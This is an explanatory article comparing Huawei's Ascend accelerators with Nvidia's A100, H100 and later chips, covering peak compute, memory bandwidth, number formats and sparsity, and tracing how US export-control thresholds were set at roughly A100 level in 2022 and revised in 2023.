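# How far Chinese AI accelerators trail Nvidia's, measured against the A100 and H100

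## What do the figures on an AI chip's specification sheet measure?

An AI accelerator is a processor for the matrix arithmetic of AI models. A language model consists mostly of weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers arranged in large tables. To run the model, a computer multiplies those tables by other numbers and adds up the products for every piece of text it reads or writes. An ordinary processor can do this, but an accelerator is faster because it has hundreds of small units that do little else. Nvidia, the American company that leads the market, calls its accelerators GPUs, after the graphics processors they descend from. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics group, calls its Ascend line NPUs, for neural processing units. Since 2022 the United States has restricted which accelerators companies may sell to China, so the gap between the two product lines interests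 officials as well as customers.

Most arguments about that distance start from three numbers on the specification sheet: peak compute, memory bandwidth and memory capacity.

Peak compute is the number of arithmetic operations a chip would perform each second if every unit worked on every tick of the clock. Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, has 432 tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices. Each core does 256 multiply-and-add steps per tick, each step counts as two operations, and the clock runs at 1.41 billion ticks a second. That gives 312 trillion operations a second, or 312 TFLOPS, the figure in Nvidia's post introducing the chip (NVIDIA, 2020). Peak compute is calculated from the chip's design, and real programs stay below it. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis got 700 to 750 TFLOPS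 out of Nvidia's later H100 on plain matrix multiplication, about 70 to 75% of that chip's peak.

Memory bandwidth is the most data the chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units each second. It is calculated from the chip's design by multiplying the width of the memory connection by the data rate of each line. The first A100 had a connection 5,120 bits wide, and each line carried 2.43 billion bits a second, for a total of 1,555 gigabytes a second. Memory capacity is the amount of data the chip's own memory holds. If a model's weights do not fit, the operator has to spread them over several chips, and the links between chips start to matter as well.

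### Die, package and memory

The word "chip" can mean a die, which is one piece of silicon, or a package, which is the finished component that a customer buys and may hold several dies. Confusing the two can double a count. Nvidia, for example, announced one of its rack systems in 2025 as the NVL144, counting dies, and in 2026 renamed it the NVL72, counting packages. Figures here are per package.

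A logic die, the one that does the arithmetic, can only grow to about 850 square millimetres, according to the research institute Epoch AI. The A100's die measures 826 square millimetres and the H100's 814, both close to the limit. A designer who wants more silicon than that has to put several dies in one package, as Nvidia did in Blackwell, the generation after the H100. The other way to get more arithmetic is to print smaller transistors. A process node, such as "7 nm", is a generation of manufacturing that determines how densely a factory can pack them. The A100 has 54.2 billion transistors, made on a 7 nm process by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The H100 has 80 billion on a slightly smaller die because Nvidia had moved to TSMC's newer 4N process.

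High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the logic die and consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another. The first A100 had five active stacks of eight dies each. The logic die and the memory both sit on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring, and thousands of short wires connect the logic die to the memory. Ordinary memory on a circuit board has far fewer connections to the logic die.

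A chip's arithmetic capacity tends to grow faster than the bandwidth that feeds it, for a geometric reason Epoch AI describes in its account of Huawei's plans. Data enters and leaves the logic die at its edges, and doubling the die's length and width quadruples its area but only doubles its perimeter. Between the A100 and the H100, peak compute in the same number format rose by a factor of 3.2, while memory bandwidth rose by a factor of about 1.6.

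### Number formats and skipped zeros

Computers store fractional numbers in formats of different lengths. FP16 uses 16 bits per number, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. One bit holds the sign, some hold the exponent (how large or small the number is) and the rest hold its digits. The H100 supports two kinds of FP8. One has four exponent bits and three digit bits, and the other has five and two, so it covers a wider range less precisely. FP4 is even less precise, since four bits can represent at most sixteen values.

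Chips run faster in short formats. FP8 halves the storage and doubles the throughput compared with FP16, as NVIDIA (2022) explained when it introduced the H100, and the chip can switch between the two from layer to layer of a model to limit the loss of accuracy. A single chip therefore has several peak throughput figures, and a seller can choose which to advertise. Nvidia advertised the H100 as having about six times the peak throughput of the A100. It attributed the gain to 22% more processor blocks, blocks that are each twice as fast, a clock about 1.3 times faster, and another doubling from FP8, a format the A100 lacks. Without the change of format, the gain is a little over threefold.

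Comparing speeds given in different number formats can make a Chinese chip look better than it is. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's Ascend 950DT, announced for the fourth quarter of 2026, delivers 1 PFLOPS (1,000 TFLOPS) in FP8 and 2 PFLOPS in FP4. Its FP8 speed is about half the H100's 1,979 TFLOPS, but the two chips seem level if the Ascend's FP4 figure is compared with the H100's FP8 figure. US export rules avoid this problem by using total processing performance, which multiplies the rate by the bit length of the format.

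Sparsity can also double a figure. Since the A100, Nvidia's tensor cores have been able to skip multiplications by zero if the weights follow a fixed pattern, with at most two of every four neighbouring weights non-zero. This halves the number of multiplications and so doubles the effective rate. To use the feature, a developer trains the model normally, sets weights to zero until the pattern holds, and then trains the remaining weights a little more. Models that haven't been pruned this way get no speedup from it. Nvidia claimed in 2020 that dozens of networks pruned this way lost almost no accuracy in inference. It described methods for using sparsity to speed up training as an active area of research.

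NVIDIA's H100 product page lists the doubled figures, 1,979 TFLOPS in FP16 and 3,958 in FP8, with an asterisk beside each format's name. A footnote in NVIDIA's datasheet for the chip reads, "Shown with sparsity. Specifications 1/2 lower without sparsity." The dense rates, which assume no skipped zeros, are 989 in FP16 and 1,979 in FP8. The researcher Glenn Lockwood lists both versions on his site, which helps because 1,979 is both the sparse FP16 rate and the dense FP8 rate. A fair comparison between chips requires dense figures in the same format. Dividing the H100's sparse FP8 rate of 3,958 by the Ascend 950DT's 1,000 gives a ratio of about four, while using the H100's dense rate gives about two.

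### The A100 and the H100 as yardsticks

Two Nvidia chips serve as fixed points in what follows. Both have shipped in large numbers, and their specifications no longer move.

| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 2020 | 2022 |
| Process | TSMC 7 nm | TSMC 4N |
| Peak compute, FP16, dense | 312 TFLOPS | 989 TFLOPS |
| Peak compute, FP8, dense | no FP8 | 1,979 TFLOPS |
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 80 GB |
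| Memory bandwidth | 2.04 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |

Even for Nvidia's chips, the figures depend on the version. The A100 launched in 2020 with 40 GB of memory at 1.56 TB/s, while the datasheet (NVIDIA, 2021) covers the 80 GB version. The table gives the fastest version of each chip, which is used on Nvidia's own server boards. Nvidia also sold the H100 as a plug-in card with about three quarters of the compute and 2 TB/s of memory bandwidth. The figures from the H100's launch (1,000 and 2,000 TFLOPS, 3 TB/s) were preliminary round numbers, but they still circulate.

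Epoch AI converts chips of different strengths into H100-equivalents so that it can add them up. It divides each chip's dense FP8 rate by the H100's 1,979 TFLOPS, so an Ascend 950DT counts as 0.51 of an H100. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's most capable chip of 2025, has no native FP8, so Epoch AI divides its dense FP16 rate by the H100's 989 TFLOPS instead. Using the 752 TFLOPS that Blablová and Rahman list for the 910C gives 0.76.

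Part of the older Ascend's lead over the newer one is real, because Huawei cut the logic silicon from two dies of about 665 square millimetres to two of about 400, probably to get more working dies from each wafer. The rest comes from the change of number format in the conversion. On a job that an H100 can run in FP8 but the 910C must run in FP16, the 910C is worth 752 divided by 1,979, or 0.38 of an H100. Neither value for the 910C is wrong, but each assumes a different kind of workload.

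The measure also counts only arithmetic. Epoch AI's list of what it omits includes memory, the number of chips that a system's fastest links connect, and the software (Nvidia's CUDA, Huawei's CANN) through which programs use the hardware. Comparing the chips by memory bandwidth gives a quite different result, since the 950DT's 4 TB/s is 1.19 times the H100's bandwidth.

### Prefill, decode and a worked example

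Which of the two conversions matters more depends on the chip's workload. A language model first processes the prompt, a stage called prefill, and then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, a stage called decode. Compute usually limits prefill, and memory bandwidth usually limits decode.

A chip can reach its peak speed only if a program does enough arithmetic on each byte it loads from memory. Otherwise, the arithmetic units sit idle while data arrives. *SGEMM-cube* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on matrix arithmetic for an early Ascend chip, calculates this minimum by dividing peak compute by memory bandwidth, and gets about 153 operations per byte for the A100 in FP16. The same division gives 295 for the H100, which makes the H100 harder to keep busy.

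A model with 70 billion parameters, stored in FP8 at one byte each, needs one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, or about 140 billion operations. During prefill, the chip processes the prompt's tokens together, so it loads each weight once and uses it for all of them. With a long enough prompt, arithmetic speed limits throughput. At its peak of 1,979 TFLOPS, an H100 processes about 14,100 tokens a second. An Ascend 950DT, at 1 PFLOPS, processes about 7,100.

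In decode, the model must finish each token before starting the next. For a single user, the chip must read all 70 GB of weights for every token, and it uses each weight once. Dividing memory bandwidth by 70 GB gives about 48 tokens a second for the H100 and about 57 for the 950DT, which reverses the order of the two chips. The H100's extra arithmetic speed barely helps here, because for each token it takes 21 milliseconds to read the weights and 0.07 milliseconds to do the arithmetic.

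Operators rarely serve one user at a time, though. They batch requests, so that one pass over the weights produces a token for each of many users. If *k* is the number of tokens in the batch, then at best

time per pass = the larger of (*k* × 140 billion ÷ peak compute) and (70 GB ÷ memory bandwidth).

Arithmetic becomes the slower part of each pass at a batch of about 125 users on the Ascend 950DT and about 295 on the H100. The 950DT finishes each pass sooner up to a batch of roughly 149, and the H100 is faster beyond that, so which chip is faster at inference depends on the batch size.

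Memory capacity decides whether an operator can reach such a batch at all. For each conversation the model keeps a KV cache, a store of intermediate results for the text so far, and reads it again for every new token. With the weights loaded, an H100 has 10 GB left for the caches of all its users, or about 67 MB each for 149 of them, which is not much room for long conversations. The 950DT in its 144 GB version has 74 GB left. (Epoch AI assumes that the units shipping in 2026 will have 96 GB, which would leave 26.)

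These idealised calculations ignore the time spent reading the caches and assume that the chip runs at peak rates and that every token uses every weight. The assumption about weights fails for mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through a small part of the network, so a single user's token needs far fewer bytes and operations than the model's total size would suggest.

Huawei designed two versions of the Ascend 950 around these two stages, with the same logic dies in both. The 950PR, in mass production since early 2026, is for prefill and has cheaper memory that moves 1.6 TB/s. The 950DT has faster memory, which is scarce. In the example above, both would process a long prompt at 7,100 tokens a second, but the 950PR would write an answer for one user at only about 23 tokens a second.

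## Why did the United States draw its export limit at the A100?

The A100 is a natural yardstick for Chinese chips partly because US regulators used it as one. In 2022 they restricted sales to China of AI chips at or above a performance level almost exactly equal to the A100's. Their reasons for wanting a limit are on record, but the published rules don't explain the particular numbers, so this section infers the reasons for those from arithmetic and from what Nvidia told its investors.

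### The letters of August 2022

On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the A100 or the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia. Nvidia disclosed this five days later in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, reported restrictions the same evening, according to Fortune (2022).

The order to Nvidia came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls. *Trade Matters* (2022), a newsletter from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, identifies the order as an "is informed" letter, which BIS rarely uses. BIS can send one when it sees an unacceptable risk that a product will reach a military user. The letter takes effect without a published rule and binds only the company that receives it.

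Nvidia's filing is the best evidence that officials had the A100 in mind. According to the filing, as quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China*, the licence requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip whose peak performance and chip-to-chip link speed both reached thresholds "roughly equivalent to the A100". The phrase comes from Nvidia's summary of the order, so officials may not have put it that way themselves.

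Nvidia warned that it could lose up to $400 million of sales in the quarter, about 7% of a revenue forecast of $5.9 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2022). According to eeNews Europe's *US adds high-end GPUs to China AI embargo*, the government temporarily allowed Nvidia to make the exports and technology transfers it needed to finish developing the H100. It also let Nvidia fill orders through its Hong Kong facility until September 2023. These exceptions suggest that officials wanted to stop Chinese customers from getting the chips without badly disrupting Nvidia's operations in the region.

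### The two thresholds of October 2022

A general rule followed on 7 October, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Its chip provisions took effect two weeks later and applied to every company's chips. A chip needed a licence for China if it met both of these conditions:

- Its connections to other chips, leaving out memory, could carry at least 600 GB/s in total, counting both directions.
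- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to at least 4,800.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later named its measure of computing power total processing performance, or TPP. It is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 in both FP16 and FP8, because it runs about twice as many operations per second in FP8 at half the bit length. In BIS's own example, a chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or with 300 trillion at 16 bits.

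The A100's TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is 4% above the limit. Its NVLink connections, which join Nvidia's chips to each other, carry 600 GB/s, exactly the other threshold. On a strict reading, the plug-in connection to the host computer also counts, and its additional 64 GB/s puts the A100 slightly above that threshold. The H100's TPP is 3.3 times the compute limit.

BIS wrote the definitions to make them hard to evade. They count only dense performance, which excludes any speedup from skipping zeros. If a chip's score varies by number format, the highest score applies. BIS also assumed that a chip performs at the highest rate its maker claims in a manual or brochure. The rule covered chips "programmable to have" the listed link speed, so slowing the link in software would not have exempted a chip.

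The limit also applied to some chips made outside the United States. TSMC makes the A100 in Taiwan, but BIS claimed authority over foreign-made chips if their production depended on certain American software, technology or equipment. BIS also required Chinese companies to get a licence before sending designs for chips above the limit abroad for production, if they had developed those designs with certain American software. It cited a history of Chinese-designed chips ending up in military use.

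BIS expected 1,600 more licence applications a year, and said it would presume denial for most of them.

### Why that level?

BIS gave military and human-rights reasons for the limit. It wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military planning, and run electronic warfare and autonomous systems. It also objected to their use in surveillance of Chinese citizens. It argued that China's policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to remove barriers between civilian and defence industries, makes it hard to tell which buyers are harmless. That argument helps explain why the October rule covered all of China, while the August letter rested on a provision about military users.

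None of these concerns explains the number 4,800, though. BIS's choice of measure made the limit on individual chips, in effect, a limit on AI chips. Simulations of nuclear explosions mostly use 64-bit arithmetic, which the A100 performs at only 9.7 trillion operations a second. Multiplied by 64, that gives a score of about 620, far below the limit. The A100's score of 4,992 comes from the short-format arithmetic of its tensor cores. BIS covered supercomputers in a separate rule, which starts at 100 PFLOPS of 64-bit arithmetic in a space of 41,600 cubic feet. Reaching that would take about 10,300 A100s.

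The A100 was the chip to restrict if the aim was to slow the training of large models. Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model it released in May 2022, on 992 A100s, and the BigScience research collaboration trained BLOOM, released that July, on 384. Google trained its models on its own processors, but the A100 was the standard choice for developers who had to buy their chips. A threshold slightly above the A100 would have still let Chinese developers buy it.

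Nvidia's previous data-centre flagship, the V100 of 2017, has a TPP of about 2,000, so any limit between 2,000 and 4,992 would have separated it from the A100. BIS picked a round figure near the top of that range, which kept other manufacturers' products, and whatever Nvidia might build in the gap, out of the rule as far as possible. BIS may have chosen the figure for that reason, though this is an inference from the numbers. It fits what BIS said a year later about its "calibrated approach", which was aimed at cutting-edge technology and meant to avoid undue interference with ordinary trade.

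Between the letters and the rule, the White House changed its stated policy on technology exports. In a speech on 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the old "sliding scale" approach, under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, no longer suited the times. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

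In his speech, Sullivan mentioned neither the A100 nor any threshold, and someone who took him at his word might have expected a lower limit or a complete ban. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied to a commenter who had quoted the speech and described the October 2022 controls as consistent with Sullivan's policy. The speech helps most in explaining why the limit was a fixed number, with no provision to raise it as American chips improved.

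### What the link-speed condition did

Training a large model on one chip would take too long, so developers divide the work among hundreds or thousands of chips. These expensive chips must keep exchanging intermediate results, and slow links leave them idle. A video-game card normally works alone and doesn't need fast links.

The link threshold mattered in October 2022 because gaming cards had caught up with the A100 in arithmetic speed. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, which went on sale that month, does about 330 trillion FP16 operations a second, for a TPP of about 5,285. A rule based on compute alone would have required a licence to sell a gaming card in China. The 4090 has no NVLink and communicates only through its plug-in slot, at 64 GB/s, so it was well below the link threshold.

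BIS didn't give this explanation in 2022, and analysts have inferred it from the effect. BIS's actions a year later give it good support. When BIS removed the link condition, it exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 that their makers neither design nor market for data centres.

The link condition was weak because Nvidia could meet it without reducing a chip's computing speed. In November 2022, weeks after the rule took effect, Nvidia introduced the A800, an A100 with its links cut from 600 to 400 GB/s. Nvidia said that customers could not reprogram the chip to exceed the limit. In 2023 it introduced the H800, which kept the H100's peak compute in the formats that AI uses but had its links cut from 900 to 400 GB/s.

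| Chip | TPP | Chip-to-chip links | TPP per mm² of logic die | Licence for China under the 2022 rule | Licence for China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 6.0 | yes | yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | 6.0 | no | yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 GB/s | 19.4 | yes | yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 GB/s | 19.4 | no | yes |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | none | 8.7 | no | yes, or advance notice to BIS |

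The delay from slower links depends on how long a Chinese developer's chips spend waiting for each other. If a training run on H100s spends 10% of its time on transfers over these links, the same run takes 12.5% longer on H800s, because the transfers take 2.25 times as long. Under the same assumption, using A800s instead of A100s adds 5%. (The true delay could be shorter, because programs can do some arithmetic while data is in transit, or longer for a model that needs more communication.) A buyer could make up for a delay of that size by adding chips. By contrast, a chip held to a TPP of 4,800 would have had less than a third of the H100's arithmetic capacity.

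### From link speed to density

BIS announced its revision in October 2023, effective 17 November. BIS said it had learned of chips outside the 2022 limits that offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It did not name them there, but the A800 and H800 fit the description closely.

To cover those two chips, BIS only had to drop the link condition, because both are above 4,800 in TPP. The revised thresholds contain no link speed at all. (One of BIS's replies to commenters in the same document says that it is keeping the parameter, which doesn't match the thresholds it then sets out.)

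The other new measure, performance density, is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its logic dies in square millimetres. Without it, a manufacturer could still have sold smaller chips just below the 4,800 TPP threshold, and a customer could have bought more of them. The A100's performance density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.04.

Scaling down a chip's design lowers its TPP but not its density. If Nvidia had cut the A100's design in half, each half would have a TPP of 2,496, well under the limit, and two of them would do the work of one A100. But each half would also have half the area, 413 square millimetres, so its density would still be 6.04.

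Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. The A100 exceeds the density threshold by 2%. BIS did not say in its explanation why it chose 5.92, but a chip with a TPP of 4,800 and an area of about 811 square millimetres would have that density. That area is close to the size of the A100's die and to the largest die that factories can print, so the threshold looks like the old compute limit restated for a full-size chip.

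Sellers had to notify BIS before exporting a wider band of weaker chips to China, and BIS and other agencies had 25 days to object. The band covered chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary, *Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items Controls to PRC*, presented these notices partly as a way to gather information about sales of less advanced chips.

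A density limit is hard to meet because density rises with each improvement in manufacturing. The H100's density is 19.4, more than three times the A100's, mostly because TSMC's newer process packs in more transistors. To sell a data-centre chip with a TPP just under 4,800 without notifying BIS, a company would need about 3,000 square millimetres of logic, more than three of the largest dies that a factory can print. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs only about 750 square millimetres, which fits on one large die. Nvidia later built the H20 for China to stay within the limits for chips below 2,400.

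The revision also dealt with Chinese companies that got chips through other countries. BIS cited credible public reports that some had bought them through foreign subsidiaries or used them in data centres outside China. BIS extended the licence requirement to many more countries and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. Chinese companies could still rent computing power from foreign cloud providers. BIS said it was concerned about this and asked the public how to regulate it.

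### A limit that stays still

BIS changed the surrounding tests in 2023 but kept the limit at 4,800. A fixed limit becomes stricter without any new rule as American chips improve. The H100 was already at 3.3 times the limit when it launched. If the next generation had improved on the H100 by the same factor as the H100 did on the A100, its chips would have been at about ten times the limit.

Under the policy that Sullivan rejected, BIS might have let companies sell China any chip at least two generations behind Nvidia's newest. In late 2022, with the H100 arriving, that would have allowed the V100 and blocked the A100, much as the actual limit did. The difference would have come later, because the moving limit would have allowed exports of the A100 one generation after the H100, and of the H100 one generation after that.

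Ordinary products also reach a fixed limit as they improve. The RTX 4090 had reached it by the time BIS first published its thresholds, and later gaming cards were bound to follow. In 2023 BIS explained that its new exemption for non-data-centre chips was meant to stop the density rules from covering more and more of them. But the exemption ended at 4,800, and a consumer chip above that still needed a licence or at least a notice to BIS. BIS told commenters that it would keep reviewing the thresholds because fixed parameters may need re-evaluating over time.

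The export limit covers only chips that China buys abroad or has made there. A Chinese company that designs a chip and has it made in China can go as far above 4,800 as Chinese factories allow. The limit therefore widens the gap only to the extent that Chinese manufacturers can't make up the difference, and many of the objections depended on whether they could.

### Objections at the time

Companies and other commenters sent BIS 43 submissions on the 2022 rule, and BIS replied in its 2023 revision. Several submissions were about lost business. One commenter pointed out that American firms often reinvest their Chinese revenue in research, which keeps them ahead of Chinese and other foreign competitors. BIS answered that it valued trade with China and had tried to keep the controls narrow, but that such concerns could not stop it from protecting national security. It did not estimate the effect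 of the lost research.

Others argued that the controls would help the Chinese industry they were meant to hold back. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace those of American suppliers. Another commenter wrote that the rule had already given China's own materials suppliers "a significant boost". A third predicted that foreign manufacturers would redesign their products without American components to avoid the rules.

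BIS largely accepted the risk of Chinese substitution. It said it was aware that Chinese companies might try to fill the new gaps, and that it had aimed the product controls at "key gateway items", goods that Chinese entities needed and that China did not make itself. This defence is reasonable, but it weakens with each one that a Chinese company learns to make, and losing the American products gives Chinese customers a reason to fund their development.

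A more basic objection was that the limit might miss its military target. One commenter cited research showing that China's weapons rely mainly on older chips made in China, and expected China to develop better ones if it needed them, "at significant cost and on a slower timeline". BIS conceded that some weapons don't need the most advanced chips but maintained that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used in weapons design do. A slower and costlier route for China is much of what a policy of keeping the largest possible lead aims for, so the two sides differ over whether the delay is worth the lost sales and an eventual stronger Chinese competitor.

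The argument about incentives is hard to settle from the order of events alone. Huawei launched its first Ascend 910 in 2019, a year before the A100 and three years before the rule. It announced a speed of 256 TFLOPS in FP16, for a TPP of 4,096, about four fifths of the A100's. The export limit therefore cannot have started the Chinese effort, though it removed the strongest competitor for Chinese customers. By 2025 Huawei was selling the Ascend 910C, whose 752 TFLOPS in FP16 give a TPP of about 12,000, two and a half times the export limit.

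## How far apart are the chips in peak compute?

The Ascend 910C has the highest TPP of any chip Huawei has sold. Its successors, the Ascend 950PR and 950DT, have roughly 30% lower TPP but outperform it on some jobs. Nvidia has followed the H100 with the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, and then with Rubin.

All speeds below are dense, in TFLOPS per package. The last two columns show each chip's TPP divided by the A100's and by the H100's.

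| Chip | First shipped | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 | TPP | × A100 | × H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | none | none | 4,992 | 1.0 | 0.32 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 15,824 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| H200 | 2024 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 15,824 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| B200 | late 2024 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 8.0 | 2.5 |
| B300 | 2025 | – | – | 13,500 | 54,000 | 10.8 | 3.4 |
| Rubin | second half of 2026 | – | – | 35,000 | 140,000 | 28 | 8.8 |
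| Ascend 910B | about 2023 | 376 (unconfirmed) | none | none | 6,016 | 1.2 | 0.38 |
| Ascend 910C | early 2025 | 752 | none | none | 12,032 | 2.4 | 0.76 |
| Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | 486 | 919 | 1,784 | 7,776 | 1.6 | 0.49 |
| Ascend 950DT | due late 2026 | 547 | 1,034 | 2,007 | 8,752 | 1.8 | 0.55 |

For the B300 and Rubin, the table lists only FP4, the format Nvidia uses in its headline figures. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so its arithmetic speed is the same. According to The Next Platform's *The Separate But Equal AI Realms Of China And The US*, Nvidia's rack of 72 B200s reaches 180 PFLOPS in FP16, or 2.5 per chip, and each halving of the number of bits doubles that. Nvidia runs its Blackwell chips about a tenth slower in ordinary servers than in racks. The 13.5 PFLOPS for the B300 is the server figure, and the rack version reaches about 15.

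The older Ascend figures are less certain. Blablová and Rahman list 752 TFLOPS for the 910C. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Huawei's Eric Xu (2025) described a system of up to 384 910Cs that delivers up to 300 PFLOPS, which works out to 781 TFLOPS and a TPP of 12,500 per chip. The 4% difference has little effect on the comparisons that follow. The Next Platform called the 910C "on par" with the H800 in raw arithmetic, which is generous, since the H800 has the same 989 TFLOPS as the H100.

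*Inside Huawei Ascend 910*, an unsigned web article from BestHub, gives the only absolute figure for the 910B, 376 TFLOPS. That is exactly half the 910C's 752, as expected if the 910C joins two 910B dies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the 910B is 80 TFLOPS faster than the first Ascend 910. Adding 80 to that chip's launch figure of 256 gives only 336, so CSET may have started from a faster version of the 910.

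### The Ascend 950 as announced and as sold

Xu announced 1 PFLOPS in FP8 and 2 PFLOPS in FP4 for the whole 950 series. Most of the products Huawei now lists are slower because of binning, in which a chipmaker tests its finished chips, switches off faulty or surplus cores, and sells the results as separate grades. Lockwood's *ascend 910* reports the grades from Huawei's white paper on the chip. The full version has 36 working matrix cores, which Huawei calls Cube cores and which do the job of Nvidia's tensor cores. The lower grades have 32 or 28.

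| Working matrix cores | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 | Where the speed turns up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 547 | 1,034 | 2,007 | top grade of the 950DT |
| 32 | 486 | 919 | 1,784 | top grade of the 950PR; 950DT in the Atlas 950 SuperPoD |
| 28 | 425 | 804 | 1,561 | 950PR in the Atlas 350 card; 950DT in the Atlas 650E server |

Dividing a system's rated compute by its chip count gives the 950DT's peak compute in that product. Huawei rates its Atlas 650E server, which holds eight 950DTs, at 12.48 PFLOPS in FP4, or 1.56 per chip. It rates a cabinet of the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, its large multi-cabinet system, at 114.1 PFLOPS across 64 chips, or 1.78 each. Huawei also advertises "up to 1 EFLOPS" (1,000 PFLOPS) in FP8 for 1,024 of these chips, but at the cabinet's rate they add up to 0.94 EFLOPS.

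The first 950 on the market, the Atlas 350 card, went on sale on 20 March 2026 and reaches 78% of the FP4 speed Xu announced. TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM* (2026) reported that Huawei promoted it as roughly 2.8 times as fast as Nvidia's H20. The H20 has no FP4, but the claim is about right if both chips run in FP16, where the Atlas 350 does 425 TFLOPS and the H20 does 148. However, the H20 is a weakened chip Nvidia made for China, with only 15% of an H100's compute. The Atlas 350 has 43% of the H100's compute in FP16 and 41% in FP8.

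Binning is common. Nvidia sells the H100 with 132 of the die's 144 processor blocks enabled, leaving about 8% disabled. Huawei's 32-core and 28-core grades have 11% and 22% of the die's cores disabled. Huawei may have turned off some working cores to save power or to offer a cheaper product, so the grades alone don't show how many dies have defects.

By the start of October 2026, neither company's newest chip was clearly shipping in volume. In its August coverage of Nvidia's quarterly results, HotHardware reported that Rubin systems had begun to ship. In September, Tom's Hardware still listed the Rubin GPU as due in the fourth quarter (*Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*). Both can be true if a few early systems shipped before the main production.

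The evidence on the 950DT is more confusing. Huawei said in September that the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which uses the 950DT, was already in large-scale commercial use. But at the same event it reported "good results" from tests of the chip and said it expected Chinese developers to start training models on it in 2027. The system Huawei showed publicly in July had 1,024 accelerators, an eighth of the maximum it had announced, and Tom's Hardware could not tell which systems customers were using. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make about 320,000 of the 950DT, the chip in the top row of the Huawei table, compared with 750,000 of the 950PR and 430,000 of the older 910C.

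### The ratio depends on the number format

The next table shows how many times faster each Nvidia chip is than the 910C and the best 950DT. The 910C has to run FP8 and FP4 jobs in FP16, so the table uses its FP16 speed for both.

| Nvidia chip and format | Lead over the 910C | Lead over the 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| H100, FP16 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| H100, FP8 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| B200, FP16 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| B200, FP8 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
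| B200, FP4 | 13 | 5.0 |
| B300, FP4 | 18 | 6.7 |
| Rubin, FP4 | 47 | 17 |

(The 910C does support INT8, an 8-bit integer format that some inference jobs can use, so the FP8 and FP4 rows overstate Nvidia's lead on those jobs.)

Huawei's newer 950DT is further behind Nvidia than the 910C in FP16 but much closer in lower-precision formats. Which gap matters to a customer depends on how well the model tolerates low precision. For a model that runs acceptably in FP4, the 950DT's 2,007 TFLOPS roughly matches the H100, which has to use FP8 at 1,979 TFLOPS. This comparison is fair for that workload but is not a good measure of the chips in general.

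Epoch AI puts the B300's lead over the 950 at a factor of 6.75, based on the rounded 2 PFLOPS that Xu announced. Against the 28-core grade used in the Atlas 350 and Atlas 650E, the lead is a factor of 8.6. Silicon area alone accounts for a factor of about two, since the 950's two logic dies are about half the size of Blackwell's two. The rest comes from denser transistors, clock speed, the power budget and core design.

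The gap is narrower per dollar. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, which gives the Nvidia chip about 3.4 times the FP4 speed per dollar. This is only a rough estimate because Huawei has not published a price for the 950DT. For the 950PR, which has cheaper memory, Epoch AI thinks Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell is a better comparison than the B300. That workstation graphics card matches the 950PR's 2 PFLOPS in FP4 and 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth.

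Rubin has two FP4 figures, 35 PFLOPS for training and 50 for inference. Nvidia attributes the higher one to adaptive compression, hardware that shrinks data as the chip processes it. The gain depends on the data, as with the sparsity figures on older Nvidia datasheets. The training figure is therefore the better match for Huawei's dense speeds, and it is 17.5 times Xu's 2 PFLOPS. Using the inference figure would raise the ratio to 25 but mix two kinds of measurement.

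### Where "five times" comes from

In December 2025 the best American chips had about five times the TPP of the best Chinese chip, the 910C, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank.

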